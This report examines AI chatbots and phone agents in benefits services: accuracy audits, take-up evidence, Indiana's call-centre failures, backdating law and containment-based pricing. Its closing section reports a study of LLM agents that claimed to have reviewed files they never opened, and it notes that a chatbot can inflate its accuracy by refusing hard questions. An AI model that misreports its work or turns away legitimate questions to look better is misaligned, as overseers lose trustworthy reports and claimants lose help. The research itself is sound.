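The assistant answered 88% of the questions within its scope, according to Government Transformation's *GDS reports improved accuracy and user satisfaction in GOV.UK Chat pilots*. If 90% of those answers were accurate, about 79% of in-scope questions got an accurate answer. Declining a question is often the right choice, but a chatbot can raise its accuracy rate by refusing difficult questions, so an agency should publish both its answer rate and its accuracy rate.

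Outside testers were more cautious. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which provides tax guidance for people on low incomes, tried the assistant in May 2026 on common tax questions, such as who needs to file a tax return. LITRG's *New GOV.UK chatbot* calls some results encouraging but warns that the answers are not always accurate or complete.

The scores for GOV.UK Chat (90%), Claude Opus 5 (77%) and AI Answers (96.7%) are not directly comparable, because the three systems answered different questions and were marked differently. Shared tests would make comparison easier. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) introduces one for British government information. The Open Data Institute, a research organisation, says it is releasing the benchmark's code and data so that anyone can run it.

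### Caseworkers with good and bad chatbots

The Canada Revenue Agency hopes AI will also help its staff give more accurate answers, according to Global News' *CRA says AI will help boost call centre accuracy*. An experiment in Los Angeles tested this idea on nonprofit caseworkers who help people apply for SNAP and many other programmes.

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers 45 multiple-choice questions each on California's SNAP rules. The questions came from a set of 770 that focused on common errors in real cases, and two experts had checked every answer. A control group of 31 worked alone. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question, and the researchers controlled how many suggestions were right.

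| Accuracy of the suggestions | Accuracy of the caseworkers |
|---|---|
| No suggestions | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

Even mediocre chatbots improved caseworkers' accuracy on average, but wrong suggestions lowered it sharply. On the questions where the researchers could compare correct and incorrect suggestions, caseworkers without help were right 38% of the time. A correct suggestion raised this to 73%, and an incorrect one cut it to about 19%. Wrong suggestions did the most harm on easy questions, where they reduced accuracy by about two-thirds.

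The caseworkers couldn't tell accurate chatbots from inaccurate ones. The correlation between their chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, close to zero. This also limited the benefit of a perfect chatbot. On hard questions, caseworkers whose chatbot was always right still answered only 65% correctly, because they often ignored its suggestions.

The study compared caseworkers with a chatbot that Nava, a company that builds public-service software, had made for caseworkers in Los Angeles. The researchers estimated that the chatbot would score between 76% and 82% on the tests the caseworkers took, compared with the 49% that the caseworkers scored alone. The conditions favoured the chatbot, because the researchers had asked the caseworkers not to look anything up, and multiple-choice options make a question easier than it would be on the phone. On a subset of 89 questions, the chatbot's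 score fell from 85% to 76% when it had to answer in its own words.

### Why a confident wrong answer can raise the resolution rate

If trained caseworkers can't tell when a chatbot is unreliable, a claimant with one urgent question is unlikely to notice either. A wrong answer can then count as a resolution, whether the claimant says it helped or just hangs up.

In the earlier example of 1,000 calls, the system transferred 400 to staff. Suppose the agency makes the software less cautious, and it answers 100 of those callers itself. It gets 60 right and 40 wrong, and all 100 hang up. Containment rises from 60% to 70%. If silence counts as success, the resolution rate rises from 40% to 50%.

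Whether callers are better off depends on how accurate the staff would have been, but the published rates rise by the same ten points regardless. If staff would have answered 90 of the 100 correctly, the change gives 30 more people a wrong answer. If staff would have answered only 50 correctly, which is plausible given the Canadian results, ten fewer people get a wrong answer.

The direction of the mistake also matters. Someone wrongly told that they qualify will usually find out when the agency rejects the claim, and may then call to complain, but someone wrongly told that they don't qualify gets no such correction.

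An agency can use audited accuracy to correct its resolution rate. In the same example, the original 40% combined 150 confirmed transactions with 250 callers who heard an answer and hung up. If the automated answers were as accurate as the Canadian staff's answers on benefits, 140 of those 250 callers would have heard a correct answer, and the rate would fall to 29%. If only complete answers counted, it would fall to about 23%.

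### How to design a test-call audit

A good audit tests the kinds of questions people really ask. The agency can take a random sample of recent calls, sort them by type, and write test questions in similar proportions. It should add extra questions on rare but serious matters, such as a stopped payment or a deadline for appeal, and report those results separately so they don't distort the average.

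Each question needs a few facts about the imaginary caller and an answer key that two benefits specialists have agreed on. The key should list what the answer must include, mark the fact that decides the case, and name any error serious enough to fail the whole answer. For the Californian with $10,000, the deciding fact is that the asset limit probably doesn't apply, and telling them not to bother applying would fail the answer.

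Testers should start with a vague question, as real callers do, and reveal the key facts only if asked. Otherwise the audit will miss the mistakes that come from not asking for those facts. Testers should call at different times of day and include people with strong accents or speech difficulties, whom the software may misunderstand. If the agency wants to compare its software with its staff, testers must put the same questions to both, and the markers should work from transcripts that don't show which answers came from a person.

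The results should include every attempt. A tester who gets cut off or sent to a website hasn't received a correct answer, and leaving those calls out would overstate the service's accuracy. Generative systems can also give different answers to the same question, so testers should ask each question several times and repeat the audit after any major update.

The number of tests needed depends on how precise the result has to be. For 95% confidence, it is p × (1 − p) × (1.96 ÷ m)², where p is the expected accuracy and m is the acceptable margin of error, both written as decimals.

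| Aim | Test calls needed |
|---|---|
| Measure accuracy of about 50% to within 10 points | 97 |
| Measure accuracy of about 50% to within 5 points | 385 |
| Measure accuracy of about 90% to within 3 points | 385 |
| Have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 70% | About 355 for each service |

These numbers are for one question per call, and an agency that wants the same precision for each type of inquiry needs that many calls for each type. The Canadian auditors' calls lasted 50 minutes on average, most of it waiting, so one person would need about eight or nine weeks to make 385 of them. That is a modest amount of work for a service that answers millions of calls a year, and testing a chatbot is much quicker.

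Imaginary callers have no accounts, so test calls alone can't check answers to account-specific questions. To check those answers, the agency can create test records or have auditors compare recordings of real calls with the case files, as long as it protects the callers' privacy. When auditors find that a caller got a wrong answer, the agency should contact that person and correct it.

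## Do people lose benefits when they get no help or wrong help?

The best evidence comes from studies of what happened to claims when help became harder or easier to get. Agencies rarely follow callers long enough to find out what benefits they lost because of a wrong answer or an unanswered call.

### How many entitled people go without?

Take-up is the share of people entitled to a benefit who receive it. An agency can count recipients from its payment records, but it has to estimate how many other people are entitled. DWP's *Background information and methodology for financial year ending 2024* (2025) explains how the department does this for pensioners. It links a large household survey to benefit records, uses a model to work out which families qualify, and sees which of them are not being paid. It then calculates take-up in two ways:

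- Caseload take-up = average number of recipients ÷ number who would receive the benefit if everyone entitled took it up
- Expenditure take-up = total amount paid ÷ total that would be paid if everyone entitled took it up

Pension Credit tops up the incomes of poorer pensioners in Great Britain. In 2023–24, 62% of those entitled received it, down from 65% a year earlier, according to Credit Connect's *Up to £2.5bn Pension Credit goes unclaimed by 950,000 eligible families* (2025). Age UK's *Can combining Pension Credit and Housing Benefit help tackle pensioner poverty* gives a lower figure of 820,000 households missing out. The 820,000 is probably DWP's central estimate and the 950,000 the top of its range. The average family missing out loses about £2,600 a year, according to a pensions consultant quoted in IFA Magazine's *Call for stronger pension awareness as almost a million retirees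 miss out*. DWP has since published estimates for 2024–25, according to UK Parliament's *Pensioners* (2026).

In the United States, SNAP reaches a far larger share of eligible people. The Food and Nutrition Service, the federal agency that oversees it, estimates that 88% of them took part in fiscal 2022, the highest rate in nearly 50 years of estimates. The agency, too, compares a count of participants with a survey-based estimate of who is eligible. SNAP served nearly all eligible households below the poverty line but only about half of those above it, which usually qualify for smaller amounts.

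Supplemental Security Income (SSI), the US benefit for poorer disabled and older people, is harder to assess. Deshpande and Li (2019) point out in *Who Is Screened Out?* that the government learns whether someone meets its definition of disability only when they apply. A household survey therefore can't reliably show how many disabled people are entitled to SSI. For older people, who qualify by age, the economist Kathleen McGarry estimated in 1996 that 56% of those eligible took part, but that figure is now decades old.

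Universal Credit has millions of claimants but no official take-up rate. DWP was still developing one in October 2025, so it can't yet check whether take-up falls when it changes its phone and online services.

### Why low take-up doesn't show that the phone line failed

Many people who miss out on benefits never contact the agency. DWP's *Pension Credit journeys* (2026) examines the reasons, covering both recipients and people who may be entitled but don't receive the benefit. David Brooks of the pensions consultancy Broadstone, commenting on the research in Actuarial Post's *Pension Credit applications down by 36 percent*, said many entitled pensioners assume that owning a home or having savings rules them out. A better phone agent can correct that belief only if those pensioners call.

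Take-up also varies a lot between places with the same rules and national service. Benefits in the Future's *Big differences in Pension Credit take-up revealed* lists rates from 55% in South West England to 71% in the North East, and suggests that the availability of local welfare advice might explain some of this. A single national phone line is unlikely to have caused the 16-percentage-point gap.

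Claims can also rise or fall for reasons unrelated to service quality. In 2024 the government limited the Winter Fuel Payment, which helps pensioners with heating bills, mostly to those on benefits such as Pension Credit. According to Age UK, DWP made 60,000 more Pension Credit awards between July 2024 and May 2025 than in the same period a year earlier, a 57% increase. Applications later fell by 36%, to 209,735 in the year to February 2026, according to DWP's *Pension Credit applications and awards* (2026). If a new phone system had started that year, an analyst who looked only at the fall might wrongly blame the system for it.

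A shrinking caseload is even weaker evidence. WBOI (2026), an Indiana public radio station, reported that the number of people on SNAP in the state fell nearly 14% in the year to April 2026, from 588,184 to 508,166. A federal law passed in July 2025 had extended SNAP's work requirements to more people, so some of those who left may no longer have been eligible. Suppose 100 people are eligible and 88 receive benefits, and a new rule then disqualifies 20 of the recipients. The caseload falls by 23%, to 68, but the share of eligible people who receive benefits barely changes, from 88% to 85% (68 of 80).

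To isolate the effect of help, researchers need a comparison group that faced the same economy and rules but got different help. Indiana had unintentionally created such a group almost 20 years earlier.

### Indiana replaces caseworkers with call centres

In October 2007 Indiana began moving benefit applications and renewals from local caseworkers to call centres and a website run by IBM. In *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, Wu and Meyer (2023) studied the effect on three programmes: SNAP, Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) and Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), which pays cash to poor families with children.

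Under the old system, each family had a caseworker who guided them through the process. Under the new one, callers spoke to a different operator each time, and staff picked up tasks from a computerised queue. The call centres left tens of thousands of calls unanswered. The state notified people that it had denied or was about to end their benefits, but never specified what mistakes they had made. By early 2009 the system had lost almost 283,000 documents.

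One woman missed her renewal interview because she was in hospital with terminal cancer. She phoned the call centre to explain, but the state still cut off her benefits, according to the complaint Indiana later filed against IBM.

Indiana stopped the rollout in January 2009, after the system had reached 59 of its 92 counties. Wu and Meyer compared enrolment in those counties with enrolment in the others, before and after the change, using records covering nearly three million recipients. With this method, called difference-in-differences, they attribute a gap to the new system only if it opens after the system arrives. They left out the state's two most populous counties, which were too different from the rest for a fair comparison. SNAP enrolment in the two groups had moved almost in parallel for the previous 18 years, which makes the comparison fairly convincing.

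The table shows how far enrolment fell in the automated counties relative to the others.

| Programme | One year after the change | Average over three years | Six years after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNAP | 15% | 10.1% | 3%, possibly chance |
| TANF | 24% | 19.0% | No difference |
| Medicaid | 4% | 2.8% | 2% |

Indiana ended IBM's contract in December 2009 and brought back more face-to-face help. Medicaid enrolment in the affected counties was still 2% lower four years later, so fixing a service evidently doesn't bring everyone back.

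The programmes probably differ because recipients had to deal with the system more often in some than in others. Most people on Medicaid renewed once a year, while families on TANF renewed every six months and had to report every change in income in between. Wu and Meyer tested another explanation, that TANF families were less able to cope with the new system. They looked at people who were receiving all three benefits before the change. Over three years, enrolment in this group fell by 11.5% for TANF and 4.2% for SNAP, and barely fell for Medicaid. Since these were the same people, the difference had to come mainly from the programmes.

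People who left SNAP in the automated counties had 7.9% lower incomes and were 5.1% more likely to be disabled than people who left in the other counties. Among new applicants, however, the people whom the automated system deterred tended to be better off. Some economists argue that a little hassle is useful because it puts off people who don't need the money much. The Indiana results partly support that argument for first applications, but they suggest that hassle at renewal removes people who need the benefit more.

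The size of the effects is less certain than it appears in the table. IBM's system reached counties in a few large groups, so the 59 counties aren't 59 independent tests. When Wu and Meyer allowed for this, the three-year results for SNAP and TANF remained significant only at the looser 10% level, and the Medicaid result could have been due to chance. The study also can't separate the effects of the call centres, the lost documents and the stricter treatment of mistakes, because all three began together.

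### What happened when Social Security closed offices

SSA closed 118 local offices between 2000 and the mid-2010s. These offices help people apply for disability benefits, often by phone, but other officials make the medical decision. A closure therefore removes help without changing who qualifies.

Deshpande and Li compared areas that had just lost their nearest office with areas that would lose theirs more than two years later. Comparing areas that lost offices with areas that kept them could mislead, because SSA may well have closed offices in places that were already different. Among the offices that closed, the researchers found nothing that consistently predicted when each would close, and the two groups of areas followed similar trends before the closures.

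Disability applications fell by 10% in the areas that lost an office, and the number of people awarded benefits fell by 16%. The drop lasted at least two years and was largest among people with moderately severe conditions, little education and low earnings.

Deshpande and Li judge how well a programme is targeted by the chance that an applicant succeeds. After a closure, that chance fell to 0.93 times its previous level, or (1 − 0.16) ÷ (1 − 0.10). If closures had mainly put off people with weak cases, the chance would have risen.

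Each affected zip code had 3.3 fewer applications and 2.6 fewer awards per quarter. If all the lost awards came from the missing applications, nearly four in five of those applications would have succeeded. But some of the people who lost awards may have still applied and, without help, sent in weaker evidence, and in both cases entitled people did not get benefits.

The most useful result for phone services is that the researchers attribute 54% of the fall in applications to congestion at the neighbouring offices, 42% to other burdens of switching offices and only 4% to the longer drive. One explanation they offer is that more people contact local offices by phone than in person, and crowded offices are slow to serve both groups.

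The wait for someone who walked in rose by less than five minutes, which alone seems unlikely to stop many people from applying for years of income. The longer wait is probably a sign of broader strain, such as less time for each applicant. The number of applications that took more than 40 days to process also rose by 70%.

Deshpande and Li estimate that the closures cost society $5.40 for every dollar saved. The estimate depends on who counts as deserving the benefit. Under the strictest standard they tried, which includes only people with the most severe conditions, the closures were a net gain.

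### Two experiments with SNAP applicants

Two randomised experiments changed the help people got without changing the rest of the system. In *Take-Up and Targeting*, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo tested the effect of information and practical help on about 30,000 older people who were not on SNAP but probably qualified for it. According to J-PAL's *The Impact of Informational Mailings on SNAP Enrollment in the United States*, the participants lived in Pennsylvania, were at least 60 and were already enrolled in Medicaid.

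| What people received | Enrolled in SNAP within nine months |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 6% |
| A message that they probably qualified | 11% |
| The same message and an offer of help with applying | 18% |

Correct information alone nearly doubled enrolment, and the offer of help tripled it. This suggests that a benefits line is useful when it tells callers they qualify and sends them to a form, but would reach considerably more people by helping them fill it in. Even so, 82% of those offered help did not enrol. Deshpande and Li note that the people this help brought in were healthier and entitled to smaller benefits than typical recipients, the opposite of the pattern they found for disability benefits. Whether help matters most to the neediest people may therefore depend on the programme.

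The other experiment tested a change to the SNAP interview, a step that often ends in a procedural denial. Applicants normally have to complete the interview, and a county can refuse someone who misses it without deciding whether they qualify. In Los Angeles, a caseworker usually phoned the applicant at a time the county had set. In *Administrative Burden and Procedural Denials*, Eric Giannella, Tatiana Homonoff and colleagues randomly chose some of about 65,000 applicants to get early access to a line they could call for an interview when it suited them.

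This raised approvals by about six percentage points and doubled early approvals. Both groups faced the same income rules, so the county must have been turning away some eligible people just because they had missed a call. Longer-term participation rose less, by just over two percentage points. Many of the people refused under the usual system probably applied again later, but they would have gone without food assistance in the meantime.

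SNAP can also reach people without a phone call. Several US states simplified SNAP enrolment for older people who already received SSI. Kleinman (2026) found that this raised take-up by 8 to 13 percentage points, from roughly half, and that automatic enrolment worked best. An AI agent that explains a form well may still raise take-up less than an agency that uses data it already has instead of asking for the form.

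### From call centres to AI agents

None of these studies tested an AI agent. Indiana's automation consisted of websites, document scanning and overloaded human operators, and the office closures happened when few people applied online. The experiments compared different kinds of help from people. Together, the studies are strong evidence that access to help affects who receives benefits, but the 15% fall in Indiana can't be used to predict the effect of a phone bot.

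If congestion was the main reason people gave up after the office closures, an AI agent that correctly answers simple questions at any hour could shorten the queue for everyone else, and more entitled people might apply. But if the agent keeps callers from reaching staff who could help them, it could cause some of the same losses as in Indiana. The containment rate could rise in both cases.

The studies are also better evidence about missing help than about wrong help. None randomly gave claimants false information, because that would be unethical. The closest evidence is the Los Angeles experiment, in which incorrect chatbot suggestions roughly halved caseworkers' accuracy on test questions, but it did not measure lost benefits. Wrongly telling people that they don't qualify probably reduces claims, since correctly telling people that they probably qualified increased claims so much in Pennsylvania,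 but the size of the reduction is unknown.

To measure an AI agent's overall effect, an agency could use the random comparison already suggested for repeat calls and also count how many people in each group later apply for and are awarded benefits.

### Missouri's interview line

Like the line in the Los Angeles experiment, Missouri's system let SNAP applicants phone for an interview when they chose, but many couldn't get through. Mary Holmes, a St. Louis woman with serious health problems, spent hours trying to reach the call centre, and the state denied her application because she hadn't completed an interview. She and the anti-hunger group Empower Missouri sued in February 2022 (*Holmes v. Knodell*).

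In May 2024 a federal judge ruled that the state's system violated SNAP law and the Americans with Disabilities Act. Missed interviews accounted for around half of the state's SNAP denials. A review of only the answered calls would have missed the main problem, because the applicants who suffered most were those whose calls were never answered.

The ruling establishes that the state made applicants complete a step without giving them a workable way to do it, but not how many of the people denied were eligible. Some of those who missed an interview may have found work or decided not to continue, and others would have failed the income test. Estimating the harm would require following a sample of the denied applicants and working out what they were entitled to.

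The contrast with Los Angeles suggests that letting people call when they like helps only if a person or an AI agent answers and can complete the interview. An AI agent that answers immediately but sends callers to the same overloaded staff would raise the answer rate without preventing many denials.

### Call waits during the Medicaid renewals

Medicaid provides data on a much larger scale. During the COVID-19 pandemic, states had to keep almost everyone enrolled in return for extra federal money. Renewals restarted in spring 2023, and states had to check the eligibility of more than 90 million people. By September 2024 they had removed over 25 million, according to KFF, an American health policy research organisation. About 69% of the removals, or more than 17 million, were for procedural reasons, such as an unreturned form.

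States also had to report their call-centre waits and the share of callers who gave up. In Missouri, callers waited an average of 48 minutes in May 2023, and 44% hung up before reaching anyone. That August, the federal Medicaid agency wrote to the states with the worst phone figures, warning that long waits could be stopping eligible people from renewing their coverage.

This concern is plausible, especially after Indiana, but the call data can't confirm it because they are monthly state averages that don't identify which callers later lost coverage. States with slow phone lines may also have had older computer systems and renewed fewer people automatically. In that case, more people would have received forms, more would have called for help, and more would have missed the deadline. Those states would have longer phone waits and more procedural removals even if no one lost coverage because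 of a wait.

The procedural removals also include people who had moved to another state or found insurance through work and saw no reason to return the form. But many others still qualified. In a KFF survey published in April 2024, 47% of the people who had lost Medicaid said they were back on it, while 23% were uninsured. The survey covered removals of every kind, not only procedural ones.

States could have learned more from the same phone records by linking them to cases. For example, among people who called in the month before their deadline, a state could compare those who got through with those who happened to call on the busiest days. If the second group lost coverage more often and then quickly re-enrolled, the wait would be a likely cause.

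### How much can a claimant get back?

How much a person loses because of a wrong answer depends on how far back the agency will pay once they claim. These rules differ widely between benefits.

| Benefit | How far back payment normally goes | What can move it further back |
|---|---|---|
| SSI | The month after the application | An earlier inquiry or proven misinformation |
| US disability insurance | Up to 12 months before the application | An earlier written statement or proven misinformation |
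| SNAP | The date of the application | Up to 12 months of lost benefits if the agency wrongly refused a claim |
| Pension Credit | Up to three months before the claim, with no reason needed | Usually nothing, except discretionary compensation |
| Universal Credit | The date of the claim | Up to one month, for listed reasons such as illness or a failure of the online system |

SSA's regulations contain two protections for people who contact the agency before they apply. For SSI, the date someone asks an SSA office or official about eligibility, in person or by phone, can become their filing date if they apply within 60 days of a notice that SSA sends them. For retirement and disability insurance, SSA needs a written statement that the person intends to claim. If someone phones, can't apply before the end of the month, and would otherwise lose benefits, staff are supposed to write and sign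 that statement for them.

The other protection covers people who didn't apply because an SSA employee gave them incorrect, misleading or incomplete information about eligibility. SSA can treat them as having applied on the day they received that information, or on the day they first met the requirements if that was later. The person must have asked about their own eligibility or that of someone they could apply for. SSA prefers written evidence, such as a letter or its own record of the call, and won't accept the claimant's statement alone.

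Neither rule mentions automated answers. The misinformation rule requires that "one of our employees" gave the information, and a phone bot is not an employee in the ordinary sense. A claimant could argue that SSA chose the bot and is responsible for its answers, but the wording favours the agency. The inquiry rule is less restrictive, because a call to SSA's national number might count as an inquiry to an SSA office even if a bot answers. The bot would still have to recognise the question as an inquiry about SSI and prompt SSA to send the notice. If it treats the call as a completed request for general information, SSA may have no record that the person asked about claiming.

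Automation could make these claims easier to prove, because software can keep an exact transcript while a human adviser may leave only a short note. This helps the claimant only if SSA keeps the transcript, can find it months later and accepts that the rule applies.

British law is stricter about people who never claimed. DWP can correct a past decision at any time if it resulted from "official error", which broadly means a mistake by a DWP officer that nobody outside the department contributed to. But someone who was talked out of claiming has no decision to correct. Wrong advice is also not a listed reason for backdating Universal Credit. The person can ask DWP for a special payment for poor administration, but these payments are discretionary and carry no right of appeal to a tribunal.

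The Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make benefit decisions when an officer is responsible for its operation, so someone whose claim a computer wrongly rejected has a decision to challenge. The Act doesn't turn a chatbot's informal "you probably won't qualify" into a decision.

People who lose a benefit at renewal are often in a better position than those who never claimed it. Someone who loses Medicaid for not returning a form generally has 90 days to send it in without starting a new application. They also receive a notice with a date on it, and they have a right to appeal.

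### A wrong answer in April and an application in October

In an invented case, a 67-year-old American man has no income and very little in savings. He meets every condition for SSI, which pays up to $994 a month in 2026. On 14 April he calls SSA and asks whether he can get any money. The phone bot confuses SSI with retirement benefits, as it did in some of AARP's test calls, and tells him that he hasn't worked long enough. He thanks it and hangs up. In October a neighbour tells him about SSI, and he applies on the 14th.

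| Date | What the phone records contain | What happens to the man |
|---|---|---|
| 14 April | A call handled by automation, with no transfer | He is entitled to SSI but doesn't apply |
| 28 April | No repeat call within 14 days | He still has no income |
| 14 October | Nothing that connects his application to the April call | He applies for SSI |
| November | Nothing | SSI becomes payable |

SSI starts in the month after the filing date, so the date SSA accepts decides how much he gets.

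| Filing date | First month payable | Loss from the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 14 October | November | 6 × $994 = $5,964 |
| 14 April | May | Nothing, once SSA pays the arrears |

If an employee had given him the same answer and SSA had a record of it, the misinformation rule could restore the April date. Because a bot gave it, he might have to rely on the inquiry rule, which he would first need to know about. Even if he succeeds, he will have gone six months without the money, and SSA normally makes back payments of this size in instalments six months apart. In most states SSI also comes with Medicaid, so he may have unpaid medical bills too.

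If he had instead been a disabled worker claiming disability insurance, the ordinary 12 months of back pay could have covered the whole delay without any argument about the phone call.

In Britain, he might have been claiming Pension Credit. It has guaranteed a single pensioner £238 a week since April 2026, up from the £227.10 that Flanagan's *Pension credit claims fall* gives for 2025–26. A pensioner with £198 a week would be due a top-up of £40 a week. If a wrong answer delayed the claim by 26 weeks, they would miss £1,040. Three months of backdating would return about £520, and they would permanently lose the rest unless DWP agreed to compensate them.

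## Do these measures reward turning people away?

A wrong answer that costs a claimant six months of benefits can still count as a call handled by automation. Anyone whose pay, budget or reputation depends on that count gains as much from a wrong answer as from a right one.

More generally, people who are rewarded for raising a proxy tend to choose the easiest way to raise it. Suppose an agency wants to raise its containment rate by five points. It could connect the phone software to its records so that callers can change their address during the call, or it could have the software suggest the website once more before transferring anyone. Either change might raise the rate, but the second is far easier and may work mainly by making callers give up.

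Intent, incentive and effect need separate proof. Proving intent requires evidence that someone wanted callers to go without help. Proving an incentive only requires evidence that someone gains when callers go without help, even if nobody planned it. Proving an effect requires evidence that the incentive changed the service and that people lost out as a result.

### A model with two tasks

The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom, in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), studied what happens when a worker has several tasks and the employer can't measure them all equally well. A small version of their model fits a phone line. Suppose the team that runs an AI agent splits its effort between two tasks:

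- m is work that ends more calls without a transfer, which the agency can measure
- u is work that checks whether callers' problems were solved, which it can't

The agency pays a bonus of b for each unit of m. The team also takes pride in its work, which is worth 6 to it for each unit of either task. Against this, effort has a cost that rises as the team does more:

Team's payoff = b × m + 6 × (m + u) − ½ × (m² + u² + m × u)

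Because of the m × u term, each task gets harder as the team does more of the other. The team does best when the extra effort of doing one more unit of either task equals the extra benefit, which gives b + 6 = m + ½u for the measured task and 6 = u + ½m for the unmeasured one. The solution is m = 4 + 4b/3 and u = 4 − 2b/3.

| Bonus (b) | Measured work (m) | Unmeasured work (u) | Value to callers if both tasks matter equally | Value to callers if u matters three times as much |
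|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 14 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

A bonus of 3 doubles the measured work and halves the checking, even though nobody on the team wants callers to suffer. Here the team gives up one unit of checking for every two units of measured work it adds, so the bonus harms callers only if a unit of checking is worth more than twice as much to them as a unit of measured work. That is unlikely for calls about payment dates but quite likely for calls about disputed debts.

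Work on one task can also help with the other. Better speech recognition, for example, lets the software finish more calls and give more relevant answers. If most of the team's work is like that, the m × u term changes sign and the bonus increases both kinds of work.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* shows that an employer may do best to pay a fixed wage even when it has good measures and workers respond strongly to incentives. In the last column of the table, the best bonus is zero.

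### What agencies gain

Benefit agencies have reasons to favour calls that end early. DWP regards deflection as the most effective way to cut costs, and the Canada Revenue Agency scored staff more heavily on call length than on accuracy. Public dashboards can have a similar effect. After SSA stopped publishing callback waits but kept an average that counts callback waits as zero, a manager judged on the public figures had more reason to offer callbacks than to make them quickly.

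The existence of these incentives doesn't prove that managers acted on them. HMRC did deliberately end some calls, but it believed those callers could finish online, so this doesn't show that it wanted them to go without help.

Indiana is the clearest example of an agency meeting its savings goal while its service failed. When the state cancelled its contract with IBM in October 2009, Governor Mitch Daniels said it was still on track to save taxpayers hundreds of millions of dollars but that the service improvements had not arrived. Chief Judge Vaidik quotes his statement in the Indiana Court of Appeals ruling *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation* (2014). The governor also said that fraud appeared to have stopped, so some of the savings may have come from less fraud rather than from people losing help.

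### Indiana's contract with IBM

Under the ten-year, $1.3 billion contract, IBM faced penalties of $150,000 to $350,000 for missing an important stage of the rollout, but only $500 to $5,000 for missing a "key performance indicator", such as processing applications on time. The state paid IBM roughly $12 million a month, so a $5,000 penalty was about 0.04% of a month's payments.

The trial court found that IBM consistently met 19 of 24 indicators, including those for scanning documents and keeping the system available, but consistently missed the timeliness targets. The penalty was the same for each indicator, so IBM paid no more for late decisions on food assistance than for problems with the scanners. According to JD Supra, a legal publisher, the state also accused IBM of missing its target for abandoned calls. The contract therefore measured how many callers gave up, but the penalty for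 ignoring them was small.

There was no such penalty for inaccurate processing while the system was running. Justice David (2016), in the Indiana Supreme Court's ruling of the same name, explains that the measures of processing accuracy were to take effect only once the new system covered the whole state, which never happened. The trade magazine Government Technology reported that Indiana's IVR was handling 40% of calls, but that figure does not show what happened to those callers.

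Eubanks (2013), in *caseworkers vs computers*, argues that speed targets created "perverse incentives". To clear backlogs, the system cut people off from benefits for "failure to cooperate" if they missed a phone appointment or hung up after 30 or 50 minutes on hold. A refusal clears a case from the backlog just as an approval does. If the applicant appealed, the state, not IBM, paid for the hearing.

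The Los Angeles Times' *Indiana's bumpy road to privatization* (2011) describes another patient, an 80-year-old woman, who lost benefits because she missed a call while in the hospital. The state took months to restore her Medicaid payment of $97 a month, and did so under pressure from legal-aid lawyers.

Such cases show that people lost benefits over missed calls, but not that staff closed the cases to meet a target. IBM kept missing its timeliness targets, so if anyone closed cases for that reason, it wasn't enough to meet them. Daniels said IBM had tried hard, and he blamed "a flawed concept".

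The state and IBM sued each other. In 2012 the trial court sided with IBM, partly because it saw paying the penalties for lateness as an alternative way of fulfilling the contract. The state Supreme Court rejected this reasoning in 2016, because the contract let the state terminate even after IBM had paid the penalties. It ruled that IBM's repeated failures added up to a material breach, meaning one serious enough to justify ending the contract.

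*International Business Machines Corporation v. State of Indiana* (David, 2019) upheld damages of $128 million, or about $78 million after deducting what the state owed IBM. One judge dissented in part because most of the award covered the state's move to a more expensive system that IBM had never agreed to provide. The award came almost ten years after the state cancelled the contract, and it compensated the state for its own costs, not the people who had lost benefits.

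### Payment per resolution

Some companies that sell AI agents now charge for each case the software resolves. Fin, Intercom's customer-service agent, costs $0.99 per "outcome" on top of a monthly plan. An outcome can be a resolution that the customer confirms, or an "assumed resolution", which Fin records when the customer doesn't reply within 24 hours of an answer. Intercom therefore charges its client $0.99 when a customer leaves in frustration without asking for more help, but nothing when the customer asks for a person.

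If a phone line used these terms for the earlier example of 1,000 calls, and directions to a website counted as an answer, the supplier would charge for the 150 confirmed transactions, the 250 callers who heard an answer and the 120 sent to the website. The total would be 520 × $0.99 = $514.80. Of that, $366.30, or 71%, would be for the last two groups, whose calls count as resolved only because the callers said nothing further.

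In the same example, 130 of the 520 callers contacted the agency again within two weeks. Fin cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation, but a new phone call would presumably count as a new conversation. The supplier could then keep $128.70 for the first calls and charge for the second calls as well.

The terms also discourage clarifying questions. If the customer doesn't reply, Intercom earns $0.99 when Fin has given an answer but nothing when it has asked a question. In Vals AI's main study, asking follow-up questions improved answers about SNAP more than anything else the study tested, so a supplier that tuned its software for revenue could make it worse at answering benefit inquiries.

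Fin also charges for a transfer to staff when the client has built it into a procedure, which works in the caller's favour. An agency could set up a procedure that sends every disputed debt to staff, and the supplier would earn as much from the transfer as from an answer.

Since May 2026 Zendesk, another supplier, has separated "contained" from "verified" resolutions. Both require 72 hours without a follow-up from the customer. A language model then reads each conversation, and only those it judges satisfactory count as verified and use up the client's paid allowance. This reduces Zendesk's reward when customers go silent without being helped, although its own system decides which conversations pass. Clients can look up each conversation and Zendesk's reason for the label, which should help them dispute a charge. Zendesk doesn't publish prices for the new categories, but a listing on the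 marketplace of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, gives a price of $1.50 per automated resolution.

Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* argues for this kind of contract. Sierra, which also sells AI agents, agrees in advance with each client on what counts as an outcome and usually charges nothing if the software passes the case to a person. It argues that this aligns its interests with the client's, and it probably does so better than charging for every conversation. But on a benefits line the client is the agency, and the claimant has no say in what counts as an outcome. If the agency also saves money when a caller gives up, the supplier and the agency can both be satisfied with a result that is bad for the caller.

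These commercial terms prove that the incentive exists in the market agencies buy from, but DWP's contract notices don't show whether it pays suppliers this way.

### Models that report success

Even without a bonus for containment, a language model may tell a caller that it has finished something it hasn't. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files, such as a software team's backlog or the code for a payments service. The files were short enough for each model to process in full, and the instructions did not pressure the models to hide anything.

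The researchers then compared each model's final report with a log of the files the model had opened. They counted a file as read if the model had seen at least one line that appeared only in that file.

| Result | Runs | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Read something from every file | 366 | 32% |
| Missed files and admitted it | 152 | 13% |
| Missed files and didn't mention it | 213 | 19% |
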